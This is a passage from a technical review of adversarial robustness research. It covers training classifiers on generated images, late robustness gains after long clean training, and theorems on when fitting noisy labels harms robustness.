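In 2023, Wang, Pang and colleagues used a better generative model and trained for much longer. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) lists results from this recipe on CIFAR-10.

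| Network | Generated images | Epochs | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 400 | 63.35 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 800 | 63.96 |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 2,400 | 67.31 |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 2,000 | 70.69 |
| ViT-B/2 (a vision transformer) | 20 million | 500 | 66.41 |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 2,000 | 71.31 |

Only the top two rows isolate the effect of training time. Doubling it from 400 to 800 epochs added 0.6 points of accuracy against the attack used in training. Accuracy against an ℓ2 attack, which was not used in training, hardly changed, from 66.70% to 66.72%. The number of images also changes in the other rows, so their larger gains could come from the additional data.

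The number of epochs also overstates how often the network sees each image. If an epoch means 50,000 images, as in ordinary CIFAR-10 training, then 2,400 epochs is 120 million images. With a pool of 20 million generated images, the network sees each one at most about six times. In Rice and colleagues' runs, the network saw every training image 200 times, so it had far more opportunity to memorise the hard ones.

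None of these results shows a point at which training on generated images starts to reduce robustness. Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.71% network trained for the equivalent of 10,000 ordinary epochs, with few repeats of each generated image. A pool of 1 million images would probably reach its useful limit much sooner, but the comparison between 400 and 800 epochs does not clearly show that limit.

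Extra epochs may not be the best use of compute, even when they still help. Huang and colleagues added a loss term that pulls the classifier's representations of attacked images towards those of the generative model. With 1 million generated images, this method reached 64.09% after 400 epochs, slightly more than the original recipe reached after 800. It also raised accuracy under the unseen ℓ2 attack to 69.2%, while doubling the training time had made almost no difference to that accuracy.

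## Long ordinary training and late gains in robustness

Long adversarial training on a fixed set of images tends to make a network less robust on new ones. With ordinary training, robustness sometimes rises long after the network has fitted its training set exactly. In all the experiments below, the networks were trained on clean data and attacked only in testing.

The late gain in robustness resembles grokking, in which test accuracy jumps long after training accuracy has reached 100%. Researchers first saw grokking in small transformers that learned modular arithmetic. In a typical task, the network receives two whole numbers below 113 and must give the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. A network trained on 40% of the 12,769 possible pairs can memorise its training pairs while doing no better than guessing on the rest, then learn to answer the rest correctly much later. *A Survey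 on Grokking* (Bertolotti and Cazzola, 2026) reviews the many theories of why this happens.

### Robustness that arrives late

Humayun and colleagues looked for a similar delay in accuracy on attacked test images. Their main example is a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation, a standard operation that recentres and rescales each unit's input using the current batch of images. They attacked the test images with ten-step ℓ∞ PGD throughout training. Accuracy under attack began to rise after about 10,000 training steps and nearly matched clean accuracy after about 200,000. They used batches of 64 to 512 images with this architecture, so 200,000 steps is roughly 250 to 2,000 passes through the training set.

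The paper tests six perturbation budgets from 0.03 to 0.20 but does not specify which one the ResNet-18 result refers to. On the 0–255 pixel scale, these budgets range from 7.65, just under the usual 8, to 51.

Robustness also came late in several other networks:

- a fully connected network trained on 1,000 MNIST images, under 100-step PGD with budgets from the same range
- convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a ResNet-18 on Imagenette (ten easy ImageNet classes), under ten-step PGD with budgets from the same range
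- a small GPT-style model that predicts the next character of Shakespeare, under PGD with ε = 0.03 applied to the vectors that represent the characters

Robustness did not always rise steadily. In an MNIST network that started with weights eight times their normal size, it rose and fell repeatedly.

### Borders that move away from the data

Each unit in a ReLU network has a border in the space of images, where its weighted input crosses zero and the unit switches on or off. Together, the borders divide the space into regions. No unit switches inside a region, so the network's output there is a linear function of the image plus a constant, and its slope can change only at a border.

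Local complexity estimates how many borders lie close to an image. To measure it, Humayun and colleagues usually chose 25 random perpendicular directions and moved a tiny distance both ways along each, which gave 50 points around the image. They passed these points through the network and counted, across all layers, the units that were on at some points and off at others, since the border of such a unit runs between those points. The count is not exact because the later layers distort the neighbourhood, but in a small network it followed the same trend as an exact count of regions.

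Local complexity around the training images typically fell at the start of training, rose while the network was fitting the training set, and then fell again. The second fall always came before the late gain in robustness. During it, the borders between regions moved away from the images and gathered near the decision boundary, which Humayun and colleagues called region migration. In one MNIST network, they counted the regions in four equally large windows on two-dimensional slices of the input space. The two windows near the decision boundary contained about 88,000 and 123,000 regions, and the two further away contained about 32,000 and 33,000.

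After migration, the output is much smoother around each image and changes sharply near the decision boundary. This is separate from the shape of the boundary, which may still bend around the data.

Having few borders nearby is not enough to make a network robust, because the slope around the image also has to be small compared with the lead of the correct class. A linear classifier has no borders, yet an attacker can fool it by shifting thousands of pixels slightly. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that, apart from some small correction terms, the average slope over the data is at most a constant times the local complexity times the greatest steepness of the layers that follow. A fall in local complexity therefore lowers this limit on the slope if those layers do not become steeper. Patel and Montúfar found that this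 steepness changes during training, so the slope and the local complexity do not always rise and fall together.

They also repeated the MNIST experiment with a four-layer network and 1,000 images, and found that robustness rose as local complexity and the average slope fell. The replication is useful, but it uses almost the same small setting as the original. Neither paper explains why the borders migrate so late in training.

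### Why batch normalisation prevents it

For each unit, batch normalisation subtracts the average weighted input over the batch, which puts the unit's border, where the weighted input is zero, in the middle of the data. Suppose a unit's weighted inputs for three images are 2, 3 and 7. Their average squared distance to the border, in units of weighted input, is (4 + 9 + 49)/3 ≈ 20.7. Subtracting the mean of 4 changes the inputs to −2, −1 and 3 and reduces the average squared distance to about 4.7, the smallest value any shift can give.

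Batch normalisation works against migration but doesn't rule it out, because each unit also has a learned shift that could move its border away again. When Humayun and colleagues added batch normalisation to their networks on CIFAR-10, the late gain in robustness either did not appear or was much delayed. In a ResNet-18 with batch normalisation trained on ImageNet, local complexity around test images kept rising. Most convolutional image classifiers use batch normalisation, which may be one reason nobody noticed the effect earlier.

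Larger batches, wider or deeper networks and more correctly labelled images all made robustness appear earlier. More randomly labelled images delayed the migration, presumably because the network had more to memorise. Strong weight decay also delayed robustness, although it is the most reliable way to produce grokking on clean test data.

### Margins that keep growing

An earlier theory also predicts that longer ordinary training can improve robustness. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) studies networks in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property. The paper defines the normalised margin as the smallest lead of the correct class on any training example, divided by a power of the size of the weights. Once the training loss is low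 enough to guarantee 100% training accuracy, a smoothed version of this margin never decreases.

This happens because, as the weights grow, the loss depends more and more on the examples with the smallest lead. If two examples have leads of 1 and 2 and the loss is e^(−lead), the first contributes about 2.7 times as much loss as the second. If the weights grow until the leads are 10 and 20, the first contributes about 22,000 times as much. Nearly all the gradient then comes from the first example, so training mainly increases that example's lead.

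Lyu and Li tested how long ordinary training affects robustness, using a convolutional network on MNIST. The gradient shrinks along with the loss, so they raised the learning rate as the loss fell. Between epochs 38 and 10,000, the training loss dropped from about 10⁻¹⁰ to about 10⁻⁸⁸², and the normalised margin grew 21-fold. Clean test accuracy fell from 99.3% to 99.1%. Accuracy under the ℓ2 Carlini–Wagner attack improved noticeably on both training and test images, at least for perturbations larger than about 0.2 on the test set. Most of the improvement came in the first 935 epochs. After that, the margin more than doubled, but robustness to some perturbation sizes improved little or not at all.

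A larger margin guarantees more robustness only if the network does not also become more sensitive to its input. Lyu and Li suspected that changes in this sensitivity explained why robustness grew more slowly than the margin.

### A few very large activations

In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) proposed a mechanism for region migration. In some networks, a few activations (the numbers one layer passes to the next) become thousands of times larger than the rest. Researchers first noticed these massive activations in large language models. Fahradyan and colleagues also found them in a fully connected network, a ResNet-18 and vision transformers, where the activations grew as local complexity fell and robustness rose.

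The mechanism follows from the distance between a layer's input x and the border of one of its units. This distance is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, where w holds the unit's weights and b is its bias. Suppose w = (0.6, 0.8), b = 0 and x = (1, −0.7). The distance is |0.6 − 0.56| = 0.04, so a tiny change in x can switch the unit on or off. If the first entry of x grows to 100, the distance becomes 59.4. Shortcut connections carry the large entry to later layers, where it has the same effect.

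Fahradyan and colleagues proved that a large enough entry keeps a neighbourhood of the input free of borders in every layer. The proof assumes that every unit gives the large entry enough weight. It covers fully connected networks with shortcuts, but not attention or normalisation, which transformers use. Their transformers still became robust late in training despite layer normalisation. Layer normalisation rescales each example separately, so it does not centre the borders on the data as batch normalisation does.

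To test whether trained networks depend on the large activations, they set some of these activations to zero and attacked the networks with AutoAttack. The maximum perturbation for the small vision transformer, ViT Tiny, was presumably 0.0025, as in their other CIFAR-10 tests. For the GPT trained on Shakespeare, it was presumably 0.01, applied to the vectors that represent the text.

| Network | Activations set to zero | Clean accuracy (%) | Predictions unchanged by the attack (%) | Local complexity |
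|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny | None | 71.9 | 39.8 | 47.6 |
| ViT Tiny | Four largest | 59.4 | 21.9 | 62.0 |
| ViT Tiny | Four random | 71.7 | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| GPT | None | 63.5 | 59.4 | 11.7 |
| GPT | Four largest | 26.0 | 2.0 | 43.1 |
| GPT | Four random | 63.7 | 57.3 | 11.6 |

The drop from 39.8% to 21.9% is unlikely to be due to chance. The ViT Tiny percentages without random zeroing are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests a sample of 128 images and a standard error of about four points.

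The cause of the drop is less certain, because removing the largest activations also lowered clean accuracy by 12.5 points in ViT Tiny and 37.5 points in the GPT. A damaged network may be less stable under attack for reasons unrelated to region migration. Removing four random activations is a weak control, since most activations are small and the network hardly changes. A stronger control would remove something else that lowers clean accuracy by the same amount. The test also used finished networks, so it cannot show that the growth of the largest activations during training made the networks robust.

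### Whether the late robustness is real

Long training on clean images could produce gradient masking instead of real robustness. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) shows that once a network reaches 100% training accuracy, its cross-entropy gradient increasingly points in a direction that only scales up the logits, which lowers the loss without changing any prediction. The paper demonstrates this on modular arithmetic, but it should also affect image classifiers trained for a long time with cross-entropy and no weight decay, such as the CIFAR-10 networks of Humayun and colleagues.

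In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, once the logits grow enough that the correct one leads the others by about 17, the computer rounds the probability of the correct class to exactly 1. The recorded loss is then exactly zero, although the true cross-entropy is still positive. Prieto and colleagues found that this rounding can stop training before the network has learned to generalise.

PGD can still work at this stage. The gradient loses the part that would lower the correct logit but keeps the part that raises the wrong ones. Its small size doesn't matter, because ℓ∞ PGD uses only the sign of each entry. But when the correct logit's lead reaches roughly 100, the wrong classes' probabilities also round to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Dividing the logits by a constant before the attack, as Croce and Hein did with a published defence, could reveal this problem.

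Region migration can weaken PGD even when the logits are small. Patel and Montúfar pointed out that a small slope around the data makes it harder for gradient attacks to find adversarial examples. They proved that a small enough average slope rules out such examples near a given input, but only for networks with a single input value. When the input is an image with thousands of pixels, the output can be flat around it and still drop sharply a short distance away. One would therefore expect a late rise in PGD accuracy whether the network has become robust or merely flat near the data.

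Several results suggest that at least part of the late gain in robustness is real. In one curve from Humayun and colleagues, accuracy under AutoAttack also rises late in training. Fahradyan and colleagues followed the original experiments and trained their MNIST networks with squared error, which does not reward ever-larger logits, so runaway logits are unlikely to explain the MNIST results. Lyu and Li used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which works directly on the logits, so its gradient does not vanish as confidence grows. Extreme logit scaling could still interfere with the attack, but the pattern was the same across many attack settings.

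Tan and Huang (2023), in *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, found that networks trained on MNIST and modular addition became less sensitive to random noise after they had fitted their training data. This test doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking cannot affect it. But random noise is much weaker than an attack. For a linear function of MNIST's 784 pixels, it typically changes the output by about 1/28 as much as the worst perturbation of the same ℓ2 length.

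Fahradyan and colleagues chose AutoAttack to guard against gradient masking, but ran its gradient attacks for 10 steps instead of the standard 100 and gave the gradient-free Square Attack 2,000 queries instead of 5,000. Even the full version can greatly overestimate robustness. Boytsov (2025) built a randomised ensemble for CIFAR-10 with 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 but only 18.2% under an attack designed for that ensemble. The networks in the late-robustness studies are much simpler, so such a large overestimate is less likely.

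### How small the attacks were

The AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette use a budget of 0.0025, about one twelfth of the standard 8/255. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is less than one brightness level on the 0–255 scale, so an ordinary 8-bit image file could not store the change. On MNIST the budget is 0.03, a tenth of the 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used.

Even at a perturbation size of 0.0025, the attack changed about 60% of ViT Tiny's predictions. Good adversarially trained networks correctly classify between half and three quarters of CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255. The late gain in robustness is therefore small compared with what adversarial training achieves, at least for ViT Tiny, the only image network for which Fahradyan and colleagues give exact figures.

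These figures are a reason to doubt the ResNet-18 result of Humayun and colleagues. They reported almost no gap between clean and robust accuracy, and the smallest budget they list is 0.03. The leading adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network still has a gap of 20 points at 8/255 (about 0.03). At 0.20, the perturbation balls around some training images of different classes overlap. Either the ResNet-18 had low clean accuracy, which makes a small gap easier to reach, or PGD missed many adversarial examples. A full AutoAttack run on that network at 8/255, with rescaled logits as an extra check, would help settle the question.

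None of these experiments shows that adversarial training improves if it continues longer. An ordinary network has almost no robustness when it first fits its training set, so even modest smoothing around the data makes it more robust. Adversarial training has already pushed the decision boundary away from many images by then, and continuing on a fixed training set usually leads to robust overfitting.

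## Proofs about whether exact fitting helps or harms

Large networks can fit noisy training labels exactly and still predict new data about as well as any model could, which researchers call benign overfitting. *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (2025) proves a close version of this for ordinary training on inputs spread evenly over a sphere.

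An artificial example shows how a model can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict well, and why an attacker might make it fail. We can start with an estimator that predicts well without fitting the noise, and change its output only at the training points, so that it returns the noisy labels there. The average error stays the same because a new input almost never coincides with a training point. But an attacker can move a new input onto a nearby training point, where the prediction is as wrong as the label.

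### Wrong labels within the attacker's reach

*How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) proves a version of this idea for classification. Suppose small balls of radius r cover most of the data, each ball contains a single class, and each training label is wrong with probability η. With enough training examples, every ball contains a mislabelled one. A classifier that fits the training set exactly is wrong at that example, and every other input in the ball is at most 2r away. An attacker with a budget of 2r can therefore fool the classifier on any input in these balls, whatever its architecture. With 100 equally likely balls and 1% wrong labels, about 76,000 training examples are enough to put a mislabelled example in every ball with 95% probability.

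Sanyal and colleagues also found mislabelled training images in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their adversarially trained networks failed to fit some of these, as well as some unusual images with correct labels.

Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, worked out how closely an estimator can fit noisy labels before it loses robustness. Each label is the value of a smooth function plus Gaussian noise, and the inputs are spread over a d-dimensional cube. The attacker may move a new input by up to r, and the robust risk is the average of the largest squared error within reach. If an estimator must come within δ of every training label, the lowest worst-case robust risk is, up to constant factors,

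r^(2 min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β+d)) + average of [ max over training points within r of (|noise| − δ)₊² ]

where β measures the smoothness of the true function, n is the number of training examples and (·)₊ replaces negative values with zero. The first two terms are the best that any estimator can do. The third is the price of a close fit.

This price is negligible if δ is at least a constant times √(log n), roughly the size of the largest noise value in the training set. With 50,000 labels, that is more than four standard deviations, so a "fit" this loose hardly constrains the estimator at all. If δ is at most a fixed multiple of the noise, the price depends on nr^d, which is proportional to the number of training points the attacker can expect to reach:

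- When nr^d is small, the price is proportional to it.
- When it is about 1 or more, the robust risk does not shrink to zero however much data there is.
- When it exceeds a multiple of log n, the risk grows like log(nr^d), and an estimator that always predicts zero does better.

More data can therefore make an interpolating estimator less robust, because it puts more noisy labels within the attacker's reach. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. In one of their simulations, with r = 0.1, increasing n from 80 to 300 raised the robust risk of an exact-fitting method that is optimal without an attacker from 1.23 to 2.25. The robust risk of a similar method that smooths over the noise fell from 0.19 to 0.12.

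### When to stop ordinary training

Hou, Peng and Yang (2026) proved in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* that early stopping avoids this damage in very wide networks. They studied ordinary training with squared error, in a setting much like the one above. A network that stops after a time of order n^((d+1)/(2s+d)), where s is the smoothness of the true function, achieves the best possible rate under attack. If training continues beyond about n^(1+6/d), the robust risk is at least a constant times log(nr^d), which grows without limit as the attacker can reach more training points.

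The stopping time doesn't depend on r. Setting r to zero gives the best rate without an attacker, so the same stopping time is optimal, up to constant factors, for risk both with and without an attacker.

The evidence that training should stop earlier for robustness comes from an experiment by Peng and Yang. They used ordinary gradient descent on data from 300 cars to train a network with three hidden layers to predict fuel consumption from weight and horsepower. Over 100 random splits of the data, the median ordinary error was lowest at epoch 30, and the median error under attack was lowest at epoch 20. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, the ordinary error rose by 14%, while the error under attack at r = 0.1 more than doubled, from 1.31 to 3.04. Training longer did less damage with seven predictors instead of two. Peng and Yang left a theory of the earlier stopping point to future work.

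### Fitted noise in high dimensions

When data has many more dimensions than examples, training points are far apart and an attacker usually can't reach one. Fitting noise can still be very harmful. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) proves this for linear regression, using the solution with the smallest weights among those that fit the data exactly. As the number of examples grows, this solution's ordinary risk can go to zero while its robust risk goes to infinity, even though the true function is robust.

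As a rough calculation, suppose the inputs include 100,000 faint features, each with variance 0.00001, so that this part of each input has length about 1. There are 1,000 training examples, and their noise has variance 1. In so many dimensions the examples are almost at right angles to each other, so the model can fit the noise by multiplying each example by its noise value and adding the result to the weights. The added weights have a squared length of about 1,000.

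For a new input, the weights' effect on the prediction has a variance of only 1,000 × 0.00001 = 0.01, so the overfitting looks benign. But an attacker who moves the input by 0.1 in the direction of the weights changes the prediction by 0.1 × √1,000 ≈ 3.2, which adds about 10 to the squared error.

A penalty on large weights doesn't fully solve the problem. Hao and Zhang proved that, under further conditions, no penalty strength makes the ordinary and robust risks small at the same time.

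### Harm without noise

If the labels contain no noise, the smallest exact solution is a projection of the true weights, so its norm can't exceed theirs. Hao and Zhang concluded that the explosion in robust risk comes from fitting noise. But Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) proved in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* that an exact fit to noiseless labels can still be less robust than it needs to be. Their proof is for linear regression with Gaussian inputs, where the number of dimensions d and examples n grow in a fixed ratio.

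The labels are exactly θ*·x, where the true weights θ* have length 1. The attacker may move an input by up to ε in ℓ2 distance, but only at right angles to θ*, so the correct label never changes. Training minimises squared error plus λ times the squared length of the model's weights. As λ goes to zero, the weights approach the shortest weight vector that fits the training data exactly, which is also the solution gradient descent reaches without a penalty.

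With fewer examples than dimensions, the data reveal only part of θ*. The model's weights fall short in the true direction and also have a component at right angles to it. If p and q are the squared errors in these two directions, the robust risk is

p + (1 + ε²)q + √((8ε²/π) · q(p + q))

Without an attacker this is p + q, so both errors count equally. An attacker makes q count for more, because it can exploit the sideways component without changing the correct answer. Raising λ reduces q and increases p. For twice as many dimensions as examples and ε = 0.4, the formulas of Donhauser and colleagues give the following values.

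| Penalty λ | p | q | Ordinary risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (exact fit) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

Stopping short of an exact fit raises the ordinary risk slightly and lowers the robust risk, though only by a small amount in this setting. With eight times as many dimensions as examples, the exact fit has a robust risk of 1.09, worse than the 1.00 of a model that always predicts zero.

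Donhauser and colleagues also studied linear classifiers that, unlike these regression models, were trained adversarially, which makes them more relevant to robust overfitting. The true class depended on one coordinate of the input, and the attack was ℓ∞ with a budget of 0.1. After the classifier reached 100% robust training accuracy, reducing the penalty further made it substantially less accurate on new data, both with and without an attack.

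The attack pushed about 8% of the training examples across the true boundary, which made their labels wrong. The results were almost the same when the attack could not cross the boundary, so the wrong labels were not the main cause. A theorem gives the exact limits of both risks for this case too, and its numerical solution shows the same benefit from a penalty.

Donhauser and colleagues conjectured that the harm from exact fitting comes from the examples closest to the boundary. A strong penalty favours a large average margin, which the classifier can get from a few useful coordinates. With almost no penalty, training maximises the smallest margin in the training set, which requires small weights on many irrelevant coordinates. An ℓ∞ attacker can exploit all of these weights at once. Early stopping helped as much as a penalty in simulations, but Donhauser and colleagues did not prove that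 it does.

### Adversarial training that fits wrong labels and stays robust

In other settings, fitting wrong labels does almost no harm. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, proved near-optimal robust risk for adversarially trained linear classifiers under moderate attacks. Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, objected that this earlier proof did not establish a small robust training error. They proved both properties for two-layer networks, under these main assumptions:

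- **Data:** each input is +μ or −μ, depending on its true class, plus random noise that is independent in every coordinate.
- **Label noise:** at most a small constant share β of the labels are wrong.
- **Dimension:** d is at least a constant times n‖μ‖², and at least of order n².
- **Budget:** the attack is ℓ2, with a size α no larger than the signal ‖μ‖. The guarantee on robust test error needs α/‖μ‖ to be below a constant times √(n‖μ‖²/d).
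- **Training:** the initial weights and the step size are very small, and only the first layer learns.

The signal must also be strong enough relative to the noise. Adversarial training then brings the robust training loss arbitrarily close to zero, even on examples with wrong labels. The robust test error is at most β plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the signal grows relative to the noise and the attack. Since a share β of the test labels may also be wrong, an error near β is about as good as possible. If α reaches ‖μ‖, the attacker can erase the signal, and no classifier does better than guessing.

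This doesn't contradict Sanyal and colleagues, because the dimension assumption keeps the mislabelled examples too far away for an attack to move a new example close to one. With 100 examples in 10,000 dimensions and noise of variance 1, two examples are typically about 141 apart, while the signal, and therefore the attack, has a length of at most about 10. The network can fit each wrong label using the noise specific to that example and still classify new examples by the signal that all the other examples share.

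*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* extends this kind of result to a simplified transformer. In its data model, one patch of each image contains the signal and the others contain noise. The labels are all correct, so "overfitting" means only that the robust training loss is close to zero. Under small attacks, the network learns to attend to the signal patch. Under moderate attacks, its attention stays spread evenly over the patches and it behaves like a linear classifier. It can still be robust in this case, but it needs more training and a clearer signal. Once the attack is as large as the signal, every classifier has a robust test error of at least 25%.

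Lee and Chung's theorem gives the opposite result for similar patches because a few training images carry a signal that the network cannot represent. Together, the theorems suggest that near-zero robust training loss is safe if the network reaches it by learning signals, but dangerous if the last part of the loss comes from images with no signal it can use.

Two other results on adversarial training do not assume patches. Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, proved that very long adversarial training of a very wide network can produce the same network as ordinary training, which removes the benefit of the attacks. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, proved that when the classes are well separated and the true function is smooth, some networks have both near-zero robust training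 error and good robust test error. If the function is smooth enough, these networks need only slightly more parameters than there are examples. Shi, Liu and colleagues constructed the networks by hand, so the theorem gives no reason to expect training to find them.

### More data under a strong attack

The curse of sample size affects models that fit noisy labels closely. In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) described another way more data can hurt. They measured the loss of adversarially trained models on clean test data and identified three regimes. Under weak attacks, more data always helps. Under medium attacks, it helps, then hurts, then helps again. Under strong attacks, it hurts once the training set is large enough.

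In the main model, the two classes have means +μ and −μ, the noise is Gaussian, and the loss is linear. Suppose there is a single feature, and let u be the average of the training inputs after flipping the signs of the negative class. If u is larger than the attacker's budget ε, the best weight is the largest one allowed. If u is between −ε and ε, the attacker can cancel the feature, and the best weight is zero.

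When μ = 1, the noise standard deviation is 2 and ε = 1.5, a single training example often gives u > 1.5 by chance, and the average weight is 30% of its maximum. The average falls to 16% with 16 examples and to less than 1% with 100. The feature is too weak to remain useful under attack, and with more data the model is less likely to use it, so its predictions on clean data get worse. The fit is still correct, because ignoring this feature minimises the robust loss.

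The medium regime, which Min and colleagues place at budgets slightly below μ, is doubtful. The same calculation with ε = 0.9 gives average weights of 35%, 58% and 69% for 1, 16 and 100 examples. For every budget below μ, the average weight rises steadily with more data and the clean loss falls, so the temporary rise in loss does not follow from the training objective as they define it. The result for attacks stronger than the signal holds.

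### Which assumptions resemble image training

| Theorem | What it covers | Label noise | Examples (n) and dimensions (d) | Robustness of a near-exact fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and Yang | Any regression method | Gaussian | d fixed, n grows | Below the best rate unless the attack is tiny |
| Hou and colleagues | Ordinary training of very wide networks | Gaussian | d fixed, n grows | Risk grows without limit |
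| Hao and Zhang | Linear regression | Needed for the harm | d much larger than n | Risk grows without limit |
| Donhauser and colleagues | Linear regression, and adversarial training of linear classifiers | None needed | d and n grow together | Worse than with a penalty |
| Wang and colleagues | Adversarial training of two-layer networks | A small share of labels | d at least of order n² | Near-optimal |
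| *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* | Adversarial training of a simplified transformer | None | d at least of order n² | Near-optimal |

CIFAR-10 is very far from meeting the conditions in the last two rows. Ignoring constants, an n² condition would require about 2.5 billion dimensions for its 50,000 training images. With CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, it would allow only about 55 images. Wang and colleagues saw the same trends on MNIST, where their assumptions also fail. Benign overfitting may therefore also occur where the proof doesn't apply, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it on CIFAR-10.

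The theorems with a fixed dimension match practice in having more examples than dimensions. But their mechanism requires training points within the attacker's reach, and the mean ℓ∞ distance from a CIFAR-10 image to its nearest neighbour is about 15 times the usual budget of 8/255. An attacker who starts from a typical test image therefore can't reach a training image, whether or not it is mislabelled.

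Most CIFAR-10 labels are also correct, which makes explanations that don't require label noise more plausible. Donhauser and colleagues' result for classifiers is useful because it concerns adversarial training itself and attributes the harm to the examples nearest the boundary, much like the experiments on hard images. Its weakness is that it assumes a linear model with more dimensions than examples.

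The size of the attack may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Wang and colleagues argued that their theorem is compatible with robust overfitting because it covers attacks that are small compared with the signal. In the CIFAR-10 runs of Wei and colleagues, robust overfitting was milder at 2/255 than at 8/255, which agrees with this argument at least in direction. But real images have no single signal μ whose length can be compared with the attack size, so the theorem can't predict how large an attack must be before the harm begins.
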